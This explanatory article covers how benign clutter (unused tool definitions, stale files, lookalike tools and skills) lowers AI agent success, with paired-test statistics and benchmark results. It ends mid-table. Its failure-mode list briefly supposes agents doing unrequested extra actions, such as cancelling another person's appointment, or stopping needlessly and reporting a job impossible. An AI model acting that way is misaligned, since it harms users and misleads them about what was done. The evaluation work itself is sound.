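# Benign distractors and AI agents: how irrelevant tools, files and page content affect success

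## What is a benign distractor, and how is its effect measured?

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) that works towards a goal in repeated steps, acting through tools or a screen and reading the results. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Companies use agents to repair software and handle office work. In both settings, the agent encounters irrelevant material, such as tools it will never call, old drafts in the same folder, or an advertisement on the page.

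A benign distractor is something in an agent's surroundings that the task does not need and that no one placed there to mislead the agent. Benign distractors are collectively called clutter. Adding clutter often lowers the share of tasks an agent completes, though the effect differs considerably between models and between kinds of clutter. An agent's results also vary from one run to the next, enough to hide a small effect or make one appear where none exists, so the reliability of a claim about distraction depends on the comparison behind it.

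### One task, step by step

Suppose someone tells an agent to move a dentist appointment to Thursday afternoon. This hypothetical agent works like Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as Bolin (2026) describes it in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*.

The software around the model first assembles a prompt containing general instructions, the user's request and a list of tool definitions. Each definition gives a tool's name, a plain-language description and the parameters the tool accepts. The calendar might offer `search_events`, which takes a search phrase, and `update_event`, which takes an event's identifier and a new time. Some definitions ship with the product, and others come from outside services, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to agents. The sample list that Bolin prints has a shell command, a planning tool, a web search and a weather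 forecast that the user has connected through MCP. The weather tool is in the prompt even when the task has nothing to do with weather.

The model then produces a final message or a request for a tool call. Here it requests `search_events` with the word "dentist". The software runs the call and appends the output to the prompt. An observation is what the agent receives at one step, such as a tool's output, a page's text or a screenshot. In this example, the observation lists three entries: next Tuesday's appointment, last year's check-up, and an appointment for the user's daughter. The software sends the longer prompt back to the model, which requests `update_event` with the identifier of the Tuesday entry. After receiving a confirmation, the model tells the user that the appointment has moved.

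Everything the model does in this loop depends on the text in its prompt. At every step, the prompt contains the tool definitions and all earlier observations, including last year's check-up, so it keeps growing. The context window is the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model can handle in one call, counting both input and output. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls for one request and fill the context window, at which point Codex replaces the history with a shorter version.

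### Kinds of distractor

Distractors differ in where they appear and in how they relate to the task. The table shows both differences for the dentist appointment, again with invented examples.

| Place | Unrelated | Same subject | Lookalike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool list | a payments tool | a directory of local dentists | `create_event`, which would add a second appointment |
| Files | a folder of holiday photos | last year's dental bill | an outdated copy of the calendar under nearly the same name |
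| Page or screen | an advertisement for shoes | an advertisement for dental insurance | a second "Confirm" button that belongs to another form |

A lookalike resembles the right tool, file or button closely enough for an agent to mistake it for the right one. Whether something is a lookalike depends on the request. For example, `create_event` is the right tool when the request is for a new appointment.

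Test designers divide distractors more finely. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) includes five kinds among its 100 synthetic tools: relevant but wrong tools, near-duplicates such as `search_emails` beside `search_email_ids`, tools from unrelated fields, risky tools such as `delete_file`, and premature tools, such as `update_event` before the agent knows which event to update. The premature tool only loosely fits the definition of a benign distractor, since the task needs it one step later. Risky tools are grouped by the harm a mistaken call would do, and they may be quite unlike the right tool. A single result for "distractor tools" can therefore mix several problems.

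Recording how closely a distractor relates to the task is useful because this affects results. *No More, No Less* (2026) tested command-line agents with distractors that matched the task to different degrees. The model MiniMax-M2.7 resisted 88% of distractors that contained nothing specific to the task, 68% of those that matched only the surrounding workspace, and 50% of those aimed at the task itself.

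Broken tools and tools that return false answers also lower an agent's success, but they are not benign distractors because they remove or corrupt something the agent needs. *DuMateBench* (2026), which tests agents in office-like workspaces, separates such problems into "noisy", "unstable" and "insufficient" conditions. The noisy condition adds stale intermediate files, duplicate records and irrelevant documents but leaves the inputs the task requires unchanged.

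Rewording a request also differs from adding a distractor, because it changes the task description, which should be the same with and without the distractor. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, treats wording as a separate source of variation. The book cites an earlier study of 53 mostly simple classification tasks, in which format changes that kept the meaning moved accuracy by a median of 7.5 percentage points. Injection attacks differ from clutter because someone plants the text or interface elements to make an agent serve that person's aim. Test designers also place distractors deliberately, but only to imitate clutter that accumulates by accident.

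### From school arithmetic to agents

Experiments on how irrelevant material affects language models usually trace back to *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023). They added one sentence to each of 100 school arithmetic problems. One problem asks for Jessica's age, given that she is six years older than Claire and Claire will be 20 in two years. The added sentence is about the age of Claire's father twenty years ago, which doesn't change the answer of 24.

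The sentences came from templates, so the researchers could vary the topic, the overlap of names with the original problem and the size of the numbers. They generated 58,052 variants and tested a sample of 4,000. With chain-of-thought prompting, which shows the model a worked example with its intermediate steps, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 95.0% of the clean problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. It solved 63.1% when the added sentence was on the problem's own subject and 80.7% when it was on another subject. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy on the altered problems to 77.8%.

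Shi and colleagues also reported a much stricter score: the model solved 6% of the original problems in every variant it was given. This figure needs careful interpretation because the sample held about forty variants per problem, and a single error counted as failure. The researchers also kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had already solved. Scores on a set chosen this way tend to fall after almost any change, so the score without distractors is somewhat inflated. However, this selection is unlikely to explain a 23-point drop.

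Later work on text problems controlled more precisely what counts as irrelevant. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, generated arithmetic problems from graphs of interdependent quantities so they could attach distractors at exact points. The distractors made models worse at both choosing reasoning steps and doing the arithmetic. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) distinguished related text from irrelevant text and random tokens, and found that related text can help. Given "In Argentina, people speak the language of", the small model Llama-3.1-8B tended to answer "love" or "football". When a sentence about Russian being spoken in Russia came first, its leading answers shifted to Spanish.

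The two models in Shi's 2023 experiment could not avoid the extra sentence, because it was in the question. An agent may never open an irrelevant file, or it may open it and spend ten steps there. It can also act on what it finds, so a correct final result no longer proves that nothing went wrong. Agent tests still use the experiment's design, comparing results on the same problem with and without the distraction. But its percentages are a poor guide to how far clutter lowers the success of an agent in 2026, because both models belong to the GPT-3 family, which is several generations old.

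### The paired test

In a paired test, researchers run the same task with and without the distractors and hold everything else fixed. For files and pages, the clean condition is the workspace or page without the added material. For tools, it is usually a menu of only the tools the task needs. The most cluttered condition is the full menu, in which the model sees every available tool definition at once. Some tests add a filter, which is any step that removes material before the model reads it. Comparing two filters does not measure the harm from distractors, because neither condition is clean.

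"Everything else" includes the model version, the sampling settings, the exact prompts, the state of the files, the permissions, and the software that runs and scores the agent, according to Jarmak. She dropped one of her own planned comparisons because one arm transformed the code repository before the system saw it, so the tasks differed between the arms even though they had the same names.

A distractor can show its effect in four ways, and a success rate catches only some of them.

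- Wrong choice: the agent creates a second appointment, or edits the outdated file.
- No action: it stops, asks a needless question or reports that the job is impossible.
- Extra unrequested action: it moves the appointment and also cancels the daughter's.
- Success at higher cost: it does the job correctly after more steps, tokens or time.

A distractor derails an agent if it makes the agent fail a task it could otherwise do, or do something no one asked for. The last of the four is therefore not derailment, though it still costs money. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compared matched cases with and without distractor records and counted the agents' calls for information. With distractors, the average rose by 1.65 calls for an agent built on DeepSeek and by 0.67 for one built on GLM. For a Qwen agent the estimated increase was 0.33, with a confidence interval that included zero. The comparison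 uses only cases that the agents completed in both conditions, so it excludes cases where a distractor kept an agent from finishing. It also does not show whether distractors change how often agents act at all.

Extra actions are easy to miss because the task can still succeed. In many of the failures in *No More, No Less*, the agent followed the distractor and also completed the main task. Even a count of wrong tool calls can mislead on its own. *ToolMenuBench* (2026) reports results for one filter under six kinds of distractor tool. Success was lowest with premature tools, at 84.4%, but so was the number of wrong calls, at 0.39 per task.

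### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an agent attempts each of 100 tasks once in a clean setting and once in a cluttered one. It solves 70 in the clean setting and 58 in the cluttered one.

| | Solved with clutter | Failed with clutter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved clean | 55 | 15 | 70 |
| Failed clean | 3 | 27 | 30 |
| Total | 58 | 42 | 100 |

The drop is 12 percentage points, or 17% of the 70 tasks that the agent solved in the clean condition (12/70). Both figures are correct, but readers will often take an unexplained "17% drop" to mean percentage points. Shi and colleagues used a relative measure, normalised accuracy, which is the cluttered score divided by the clean one. Here it is 58/70, or 0.83.

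Only the 18 tasks whose result changed, 15 lost and 3 gained, help show whether chance alone could produce this difference. The other 82 had the same result both times. If clutter made no difference, each changed task would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired pass-or-fail results, calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as 15 to 3 would then be. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) gives the exact version, which adds the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 gains among 18 changed tasks, then doubles the sum to allow for a difference in either direction.

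p = 2 × (1 + 18 + 153 + 816) / 2¹⁸ = 2 × 988 / 262,144 ≈ 0.0075

So p is about 0.008, and chance is a poor explanation. Fagerland and colleagues consider the exact test too cautious and prefer a "mid-p" variant, which gives 0.004 here and leads to the same conclusion.

The pairing does real work in this calculation. Agents tend to solve the easy tasks and fail the hard ones in both conditions, and subtracting task by task removes that shared difficulty. In the formula that Jarmak gives, the variance of the average difference is

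(s²_clean + s²_cluttered − 2 × covariance) / n

and the covariance term is what an unpaired analysis leaves out. With it, the 12-point drop has a standard error of about 4.1 points, for a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 20 points. Without it, the standard error is 6.7 points and the same drop no longer reaches the usual 5% threshold.

Readers also can't judge the strength of the evidence from the two headline scores if a published result omits the lost and gained counts. Suppose the agent had again gone from 70 to 58, but with 30 tasks lost and 18 gained. The drop would still be 12 points, but the exact test would give a p-value of about 0.11.

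### Why the clean runs need repeating too

An agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next with nothing changed. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested six pairings of a model with its surrounding software, each at two temperature settings (temperature controls the randomness in the model's choice of words). They ran each configuration ten times on the 500 software repairs in the benchmark SWE-Bench Verified. Scores for the same configuration varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation.

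In one pair of runs they traced in detail, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The wording led to different first commands, one searching a single file and the other a whole directory, and only the second run fixed the bug. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) names ambiguous task descriptions, tool errors and delays in the environment as sources of variation outside the model. On single tasks, scores can vary widely between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another.

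McNemar's test already allows for part of this random variation, since random flips go in both directions about equally often, but it does not show which losses the clutter caused. Suppose the invented agent repeats the clean condition and solves 69 tasks, losing 6 of the original 70 and gaining 5 others. Eleven results have changed without any clutter, so it would be wrong to attribute all 15 losses in the cluttered run to distractors. The error grows if researchers add clutter only to the 70 tasks that the agent solved in the first clean run. They would report that 21% now fail, although 9% of the same tasks also fail in the clean repeat.

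Comparing one clean run with one cluttered run can also mislead if something else affects all of one run, such as an unannounced model update between the two. A small p-value doesn't rule this out, because the test can't separate the effect of such a change from the effect of the clutter. Alternating clean and cluttered attempts reduces the risk.

The number of repeats needed depends on the size of the effect. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that, at the typical spread they observed, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 9 runs per configuration and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36, while one run may be enough for a 10-point difference. These figures are for 500 tasks. With 100 tasks of similar difficulty, the spread is about √5 times as wide, roughly 3.4 points instead of 1.5, so more runs are needed. Jarmak regards three repeats per configuration as a workable minimum. In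 one of her comparisons, a configuration led by 0.054 after a single run but by only 0.0035 after three runs of each.

Repeating runs multiplies the number of attempts a test needs. Running 100 tasks three times in each of six conditions, one clean and five with different kinds of distractor, takes 1,800 attempts.

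## How much do unused tools lower an agent's success?

Unused tools may have almost no effect on an agent's success or eliminate nearly all of it, depending on the model, the length of the tool list, and whether the test requires one correct call or a finished task. The amount of text they add is easier to measure, because in the simplest set-up the software sends every tool definition to the model, whether or not the task needs it.

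### The cost in text

Software can pass tool definitions to a model as structured entries through the provider's function-calling interface, or as plain text in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of every request. The choice seems to make little difference. When Gillespie and Perry (2026) tested both methods with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing*, the scores differed by less than one percentage point.

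The length of the definitions matters more, and it varies between sets of tools. The 315 tools in the *ComplexMCP* test environment (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) have definitions that take up about 30,000 tokens, or 95 each. The 741 tools in *LongFuncEval* (Kate, Pedapati and colleagues, 2025) take up 120,000 tokens, or about 160 each. Definitions of commercial tools can be even longer. Atlassian's *MCP Compression* puts the descriptions of a single large MCP server (a program that offers a set of tools through MCP) at 10,000 to 17,000 tokens or more per request, though Atlassian is announcing a product that shortens them.

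An agent pays this cost at every step. In ComplexMCP, Google's Gemini 3 Flash made about 11 tool calls per task, so it received the definitions 12 times, some 360,000 tokens in all. Over the same average task it wrote 901 tokens and got back 1,750 tokens of tool output. Providers charge less for input they have recently processed and stored, known as cached input. At the price ratio that Li and colleagues give, a cached token costs a tenth as much as a fresh input token, and an output token costs six times as much as a fresh one. Counted in fresh input tokens, the bill for one task is roughly

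definitions: 29,964 × (1 + 11 × 0.1) ≈ 62,900

the model's own output: 901 × 6 ≈ 5,400

Even with the discount, the tool definitions cost nearly twelve times as much as the model's output. Most of that money goes to definitions of tools the task never uses, since about ten successful calls can use only a small fraction of the 315 available tools.

### How long real tool lists are

Researchers launched and inspected 1,470 MCP servers from two public registries for Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*. Most servers had four or fewer tools. The largest had 256, and each of the next ten had more than 100. Long tool lists therefore come from a few big servers, or from users who connect several servers at once. GitHub's server had 91 tools at the time and Playwright's, which controls a web browser, had 29, so a programmer who connected both would add 120 tool definitions to the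 agent's existing ones.

Microsoft also quoted OpenAI's documentation, which set a hard limit of 128 tools and advised using fewer than 20 at a time, though OpenAI called that advice "just a soft suggestion". Both figures reflect 2025, and Easterbrook and Payne date the work to that summer in *Tool-space Interference*. The hard limit no longer seems to apply everywhere. In their 2026 study, Gillespie and Perry gave GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 up to 584 callable tools through OpenAI's Responses API, one of its developer interfaces. OpenAI and Anthropic have also added search functions that let a model look up tools instead of reading the whole list, so a fixed limit matters less.

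### Choosing one tool from a long list

In the simplest experiments, the model makes a single call and is scored on whether it picked the right tool. Kate and colleagues at IBM Research took 858 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool calling, and surrounded the right tool with randomly chosen tools from other requests. The lists grew in five stages from about 49 tools (8,192 tokens) to about 741 (120,000 tokens), and the right tool appeared at five different positions. A program compared the function name and parameters in the model's call with the correct ones, without running the call.

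The table shows each model's best and worst accuracy on the leaderboard's "simple" requests, across all the list lengths and positions tried.

| Model | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| ToolACE-8B | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| BitAgent-8B | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| Mistral Large | 0.94 | 0.00 |

Kate and colleagues report that scores drop by 7% to 85%, excluding Mistral Large. These percentages look closer to percentage points than to relative change, because they list a fall from 0.94 to 0.00 as 94% rather than 100%. The raw scores above are safer to use.

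These figures are distorted in two opposite ways. They exaggerate the typical loss because they use only the worst combination of list length and position. Budget limits meant that GPT-4o was tested on only nine combinations and most other models on 25, so GPT-4o had fewer chances to produce a very bad score. The figures also leave out any harm from the first 48 distractors, because the shortest list already held about 49 tools and no test was run without distractors.

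The right tool's position in the list could alone make a large difference. With the longest list, ToolACE-8B scored between 0.28 and 0.71 on the simple requests, depending on that position. Several models did better when that tool came late in the list, close to the request.

Distractors probably don't fully explain Mistral Large's collapse. Kate and colleagues print some of its failed answers, and the logged inputs for these were more than 127,000 tokens long, when the model accepts at most 128,000. In one, the model ignored the tools and worked out the area of a triangle in prose. In another, it called a function `prime_factors` when the real name was `get_prime_factors`. The model may have failed because the prompt was nearly full, whatever the prompt contained. GPT-4o still scored at least 0.74 with tool lists of the same length, so this length doesn't make every model fail.

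*RAG-MCP* (Gan and Sun, 2025) stress-tested far more tools, up to 11,100. Its best-known result, however, comes from adding a search step that picks out the relevant server before the model chooses a tool. The model chose the correct tool 43.13% of the time with this step and 13.62% without it, and the prompt shrank by more than half. According to *MCP-Zero* (2025), the search matches the request to a whole server and passes on all of that server's tools.

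These two percentages compare two methods on the same benchmark tasks, with no test without the unused tools to measure the harm against. People often misread them. *MCP Tool Overload* (Pilarinos, 2026), a blog post from a software vendor, presents them as accuracy falling from 43% to under 14% "as tool count grew". Even the method meant to solve the problem scored only 43%, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay elsewhere, perhaps in the requests themselves or in finding the right server.

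Gillespie and Perry tested newer models (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) on the tool catalogue of a real workplace assistant. The catalogue holds 584 tools in 110 packs, such as one for Gmail and one for the project tracker Jira. (The paper calls the packs "agents".) They varied the catalogue's size from 10 packs (51 tools) to all 110. The models only had to name the right tool or tools for each request.

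When the request named the tool ("send a Gmail"), all three models stayed above 90% at every catalogue size. Scores fell when the request described a need without naming a tool, such as "email the team about Monday's deadline". Gillespie and Perry scored these requests on precision (the share of the model's picks that were valid), recall (the share of the valid tools that the model picked), and F1, which combines the two. From the smallest catalogue to the largest, GPT-5.4's F1 fell from 58.2% to 42.1%, as precision dropped from 68% to 60% and recall from 55% to 37%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 fell more, from 66.3% to 45.9%.

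Recall overstates the practical harm here. If the catalogue contains Gmail and the model picks it to email the team, precision and recall are both 100%. If the catalogue also contains Outlook, which would do the job equally well, the same pick still has 100% precision but only 50% recall, although the user gets the same service. In the study, the number of valid tools per request rose from 1.6 to 3.2 as the catalogue grew, so some of the fall in recall comes from the scoring. The 8-point fall in precision is better evidence of real confusion, because extra valid tools don't lower precision in this way. With the full catalogue, GPT-5.4 named no valid tool for 31% of requests. A common error was picking a general-purpose tool when a specific one was needed, which accounted for 19% of its picks.

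Gillespie and Perry also checked whether F1 fell only because the larger catalogues brought in harder requests. On the 731 requests present at every catalogue size, F1 fell by 14.9 points, close to the 16-point fall for the full set. This is the closest the study comes to a paired test, although it also starts from 51 tools.

In a further test, GPT-5.4 received a list of 20 tools that always contained every valid one, with random tools filling the remaining places. F1 still fell from 79.0% to 68.8% as the underlying catalogue grew, though the list stayed the same length. The same scoring effect explains some of this drop. The rest seems to come from tools that resemble each other, which is a separate problem from the number of tools.

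GPT-4o wrote the synthetic requests, so the researchers repeated the test on 1,435 real requests from the product's users. Three linguists judged which tools were valid for each request. All scores were lower than on the synthetic requests. As the number of tools rose from 120 to 584, F1 fell from 42.2% to 27.9% for GPT-5.4, from 50.3% to 36.2% for GPT-5.1 and from 53.6% to 32.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

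### Finishing a whole task

A small drop in accuracy per call can cause a much larger drop in task success, because a task may need many calls. Suppose a model picks the right tool 99% of the time from a short list and 97% of the time from a long one. Over 11 calls, if errors are independent and each one is fatal, it finishes 0.99¹¹ ≈ 90% of tasks with the short list and 0.97¹¹ ≈ 72% with the long one. Real agents can also read an error message and try again, which reduces the loss. Only tests on whole tasks show whether compounding errors or recovery has the larger effect.

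*TOOLSANDBOX* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024), an early test from Apple, has 1,032 scenarios built around 34 tools for tasks such as messaging, setting reminders and changing phone settings. In one, the user wants to send a text while mobile service is off, so the agent has to turn service on, look up the contact and then send the message. Each run is scored from 0 to 100 by how closely it matches milestones set by a human author. *TOOLSANDBOX* runs the same kinds of scenario with no distractor tools, with three, with ten, and with the full set of tools.

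| Model | None | 3 | 10 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.1 | 75.0 | 74.6 | 72.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 68.3 | 68.6 | 70.0 | 67.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 67.2 | 64.5 | 63.2 | 58.8 |
| GPT-4 | 66.8 | 62.5 | 64.0 | 65.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 63.3 | 63.1 | 60.8 | 59.8 |

Twelve of the thirteen models tested scored lower with all the tools than without the extra ones. The median loss was only 2.5 points, and the largest was 8.4, for Claude 3 Sonnet. Some of the variation is clearly noise. GPT-4 lost more than four points with three distractors but recovered most of them when all the tools were present. Another model played the user in these conversations and made mistakes in about 8% of them. So in 2024 a few dozen unused tools lowered scores slightly and fairly consistently, though for some models the drop was hard to tell from chance. All thirteen models are now old, so the exact figures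 are mainly of historical interest.

ComplexMCP, from researchers at Alibaba and Zhejiang University, is much more demanding. Its 315 tools come from 15 MCP servers. Seven servers imitate applications that keep track of what the agent does, including a chat program, a shop, a flight service and a stock trading service. The other eight do independent jobs such as unit conversion. Many of the tools depend on each other. To send a chat message, for example, an agent may first have to turn on network acceleration, find the recipient's user number and unblock the contact. The requests don't include these steps or any tool names. The hardest of the 47 tasks need more than 30 different tools and over 60 calls.

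A program scores each run by comparing the final state of the applications with the correct one. Let T be the number of entries that should change, M the number the agent changed correctly, and M_b the number it changed that should have stayed as they were. Then

completion rate R_c = M / T

misbehaving rate R_b = M_b / T

and a run succeeds only if R_c = 1 and R_b = 0. Take the dentist appointment again, and count each appointment as one entry. An agent that moves the appointment but also cancels the daughter's has R_c = 1 and R_b = 1, so it fails.

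Li and colleagues gave every model the full list of tools at every step and ran each model three times. The table gives average percentages for some of the models.

| | Success | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 93.6 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.3 | 85.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.7 | 81.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 41.8 | 75.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19.9 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 19.1 | 24.6 |
| GPT-4o | 14.9 | 26.7 |

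The 38-point gap between people and the best model doesn't measure the effect of unused tools. The three volunteers, all experienced with LLM agents, had the same tools and documentation as the models, and typed their calls into a terminal. Li and colleagues trace many of the models' failures to habits that have little to do with how many tools they had. Models often assumed that an application started out empty. In the shop, for instance, an agent would pay for a basket without noticing a banana left over from an earlier session. Models also gave up after errors they could have worked around. GPT-5.1 did this so often that it averaged 2.55 successful calls per task, while the humans made about ten.

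To isolate the effect of the tools, Li and colleagues ran four of the models with different numbers of distractors, from zero up to the full set. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 declined markedly once they had more than 300 tools, while Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 largely held up. This is the most informative comparison in the group because it includes a run with no distractors, uses whole tasks and tests a tool list as long as all but a few real agents have. But it covers only 47 tasks, so each is worth 2.1 points, and GPT-4o completed just seven with the full set. The results for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 therefore rule out a collapse, but not the loss of a task or two. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were also weak at the tasks in general, so their decline may reflect a broader difficulty with long, multi-step work.

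The full set of tool definitions takes up 30,000 tokens a step, so Li and colleagues tested two ways of showing the model only the tools that look relevant. The simpler one compares the wording of the request with each tool's description and puts the 30 or 60 closest matches in the prompt. The other, which they call iterative retrieval, starts the model with a single search tool that it can use at any step to fetch more definitions. The success rates, in percent, were as follows.

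| What the model sees | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full menu | 55.3 | 41.8 |
| 30 retrieved tools | 13.5 | 11.3 |
| 60 retrieved tools | 27.7 | 24.8 |
| Step-by-step retrieval | 36.9 | 25.5 |

Every version did worse than the full set of tools. Step-by-step retrieval cut Gemini 3 Flash's starting prompt from about 30,000 tokens to 334, but its success rate fell by 18 points. Li and colleagues attribute this to hidden prerequisites. A request to send a message doesn't mention anything like "network acceleration", so a search based on wording is unlikely to find that tool, and a model that has never seen it may not think to look for it. The fixed list of 30 tools was also too short for some tasks. A stronger search model might have narrowed the gap, since the one used, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, predates the current generation of agents.

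On tasks with many linked steps, a missing tool lowered these two models' success far more than several hundred unused ones did. In Gillespie and Perry's single-step test, however, shortlisting 20 tools from the full set raised F1 by about 10 points.

In *OSWorld-MCP*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested agents that operate a desktop computer and can, at every step, either click and type or call one of 158 tools. When they grouped the tasks by number of "available tools", Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy dropped sharply in the groups with the most. This isn't evidence against long tool lists, because they count a tool as available only if it would make the task substantially more efficient, which makes it the opposite of a distractor. Tasks with many available tools usually have many parts, so the grouping sorts tasks by difficulty. Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy also fell across the same groups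 when it had no tools and could only click and type. In the group that needed four rounds of tool use, the model solved nothing without tools and 16.7% of the tasks with them.

In a cleaner test from the same study, Jia and colleagues turned off a filter that by default showed the model only the tools for the application in use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then saw all 158 tools, and its success rate over 361 tasks fell from 20.5% to 15.5%. The entire loss came from the 250 tasks where a tool could help, on which success fell from 24.9% to 18.0%. On the rest it stayed at 9.9%. The model also completed fewer tasks with the help of a tool, and Jia and colleagues suggest that the long list made it less likely to use tools.

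Five points is a modest effect for this test. Shuffling the order of the tool descriptions raised overall success from 20.5% to 22.7%, and nearly doubled it, from 9.9% to 18.0%, on the 111 tasks that no tool would speed up. It is unclear why order would matter so much on those tasks, and chance probably accounts for some of the difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro still did better with all 158 tools than with none, when it succeeded only 7.4% of the time by clicking and typing, so the unused tools reduced the benefit of having tools but did not cancel it.

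### Why "20 tools" or "40 tools" is not a general limit

Advice to developers often comes as a single number. The figure of 20 comes from OpenAI's suggestion. The figure of 40 was a cap in the code editor Cursor, according to a user's forum post, *Proposal for an MCP-RAG System in Cursor IDE*. Pilarinos lists both the 40 and the 128, adds 50 for the coding agent Claude Code and about 120 for Claude, and describes the vendors as having "converged on hard limits". But these numbers range from 40 to 128, too widely to show much convergence, and they measure different things. One is a product setting, others are the most an interface accepts, and one is a claim about declining quality.

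The experiments don't support a single tool limit for all models. In ToolSandbox, providing the full set of 34 tools lowered Claude 3 Sonnet's score by 8.4 points and that of the larger Claude 3 Opus by 0.8. Two years later, Gemini 3 Flash handled more than 300 tools. A limit of 20 would have been sensible for Claude 3 Sonnet but needlessly strict for Gemini 3 Flash, especially in ComplexMCP, where cutting the list removed tools that the tasks needed.

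The same model can handle more tools on some tasks than on others. Kate and colleagues judged GPT-4o's losses to be minimal with up to 741 tools when it had to make only one call. In ComplexMCP, where it had to make a chain of dependent calls, it struggled with more than 300. The wording of requests also matters. GPT-5.4 had little trouble picking from 584 tools when the user named the one they wanted. Gillespie and Perry found that a shortlist became worth its small delay beyond about 30 packs, or 180 tools, but they warn that this threshold is specific to their catalogue.

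The number of tools is also only a rough measure of how much text the model has to read, because definitions vary in length. Forty definitions come to about 3,800 tokens at ComplexMCP's average length and about 6,500 at LongFuncEval's, and a server with long descriptions could use far more.

OpenAI, as quoted by Microsoft, advises developers to test their own system with different numbers of functions before it mentions the number 20. For an agent with an unfamiliar set of tools, that means running the same tasks several times with and without the unused tools. The measured drop in success applies only to that model and those tools, so a developer who changes either has to measure it again.

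## Does the number of options matter, or their resemblance to the right one?

A long list of tools can cause errors either because it has more entries than the model can compare reliably or because it contains lookalikes that the model picks instead of the right tool. In the dentist appointment example, an agent with `update_event` and 300 tools for payments, weather and photo editing has a long list but almost no lookalikes. An agent with only `update_event`, `edit_booking`, `modify_entry` and `create_event` has a real chance of picking the wrong one, even though the list is short.

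The number of options and their resemblance to the right one usually increase together, because a growing catalogue also gains near-duplicates, as Gillespie and Perry's did. A curve of accuracy against list length therefore can't separate their effects.

Researchers can separate the effects of number and resemblance by changing one at a time. To test resemblance, they can compare lists of the same length, such as 20 unrelated options and 10 pairs of similar ones. To test number, they can lengthen the list while keeping the number of similar alternatives to each option the same.

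Most of the experiments that attempt this use skills instead of tools. A skill is a stored file of instructions that an agent can load for a type of task, such as preparing a report in a company's format. The agent normally starts with only each skill's name and a short description, and opens the file if the skill seems to apply, so picking a skill is much like picking a tool.

### Same length, closer rivals

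*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026) reports the most direct test. It used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models that were already old when the study appeared in January 2026. Each model received a short request, such as "What is the sum of 23, 45, and 67?", and a list of invented skills, and had to reply with the identifier of one skill. The models did not execute the skills, so the study measures only skill selection.

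Li started with 5 to 20 distinct skills and gave each one no competitors, one or two. Without competitors, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o chose correctly every time, even with 20 skills. One competitor per skill cut accuracy by 7 to 30 percentage points, and two cut it by 17 to 63. With ten original skills and two competitors for each, GPT-4o-mini scored 37% and GPT-4o scored 70%.

Adding competitors also lengthens the list, so those drops mix the two causes. Li separated them by comparing two lists of 20 skills. The list of unrelated skills gave 100%, while the list of ten originals and ten competitors gave 18 to 30% less, a loss that the number of options can't explain.

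Li describes competitors as skills with similar wording but a different function, such as an averaging skill next to a summing skill. The examples in the appendix, however, are near-synonyms. "Calculate Sum" competes with "Compute Total" and "Sum Numbers", and "Write Email" with "Compose Email" and "Draft Email". An agent that picked "Compute Total" would still return the right sum but would be marked wrong under Li's scoring. A model choosing at random among three interchangeable skills would score 33%, close to GPT-4o-mini's 37%. Some of the measured loss may therefore be harmless to the user, like the recall lost when a catalogue contains both Gmail and Outlook.

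*SkillCoach* (Zhu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar comparison with newer models and real skill files. It kept the number of distractors at 50 and varied only whether they were unrelated skills, skills from the same field, or skills highly similar to the right one. The models could list, search and read the files, then had to name the skills that applied. The table gives their F1 scores.

| Model | 50 unrelated | 50 highly similar |
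|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.70 | 0.46 |

Skills from the same field did more harm than unrelated skills and less than similar ones. The similar skills are closer to a real hazard than Li's synonyms, because Zhu and colleagues have in mind files such as another department's reporting procedure or a different version of a compliance checker. With the list length fixed, resemblance lowered F1 by 16 to 25 points, even for strong 2026 models. The comparison doesn't show how much harm 50 unrelated skills do by themselves, since both columns contain 50 distractors.

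An agent can make a worse choice and still complete its task. In a separate test, Zhu and colleagues had the agents carry out whole tasks that they could rarely complete without the right skill. They then added five distractors to the library, two unrelated and three similar but inapplicable.

| Model | Success, right skills only (%) | Success with five distractors (%) |
|---|---|---|
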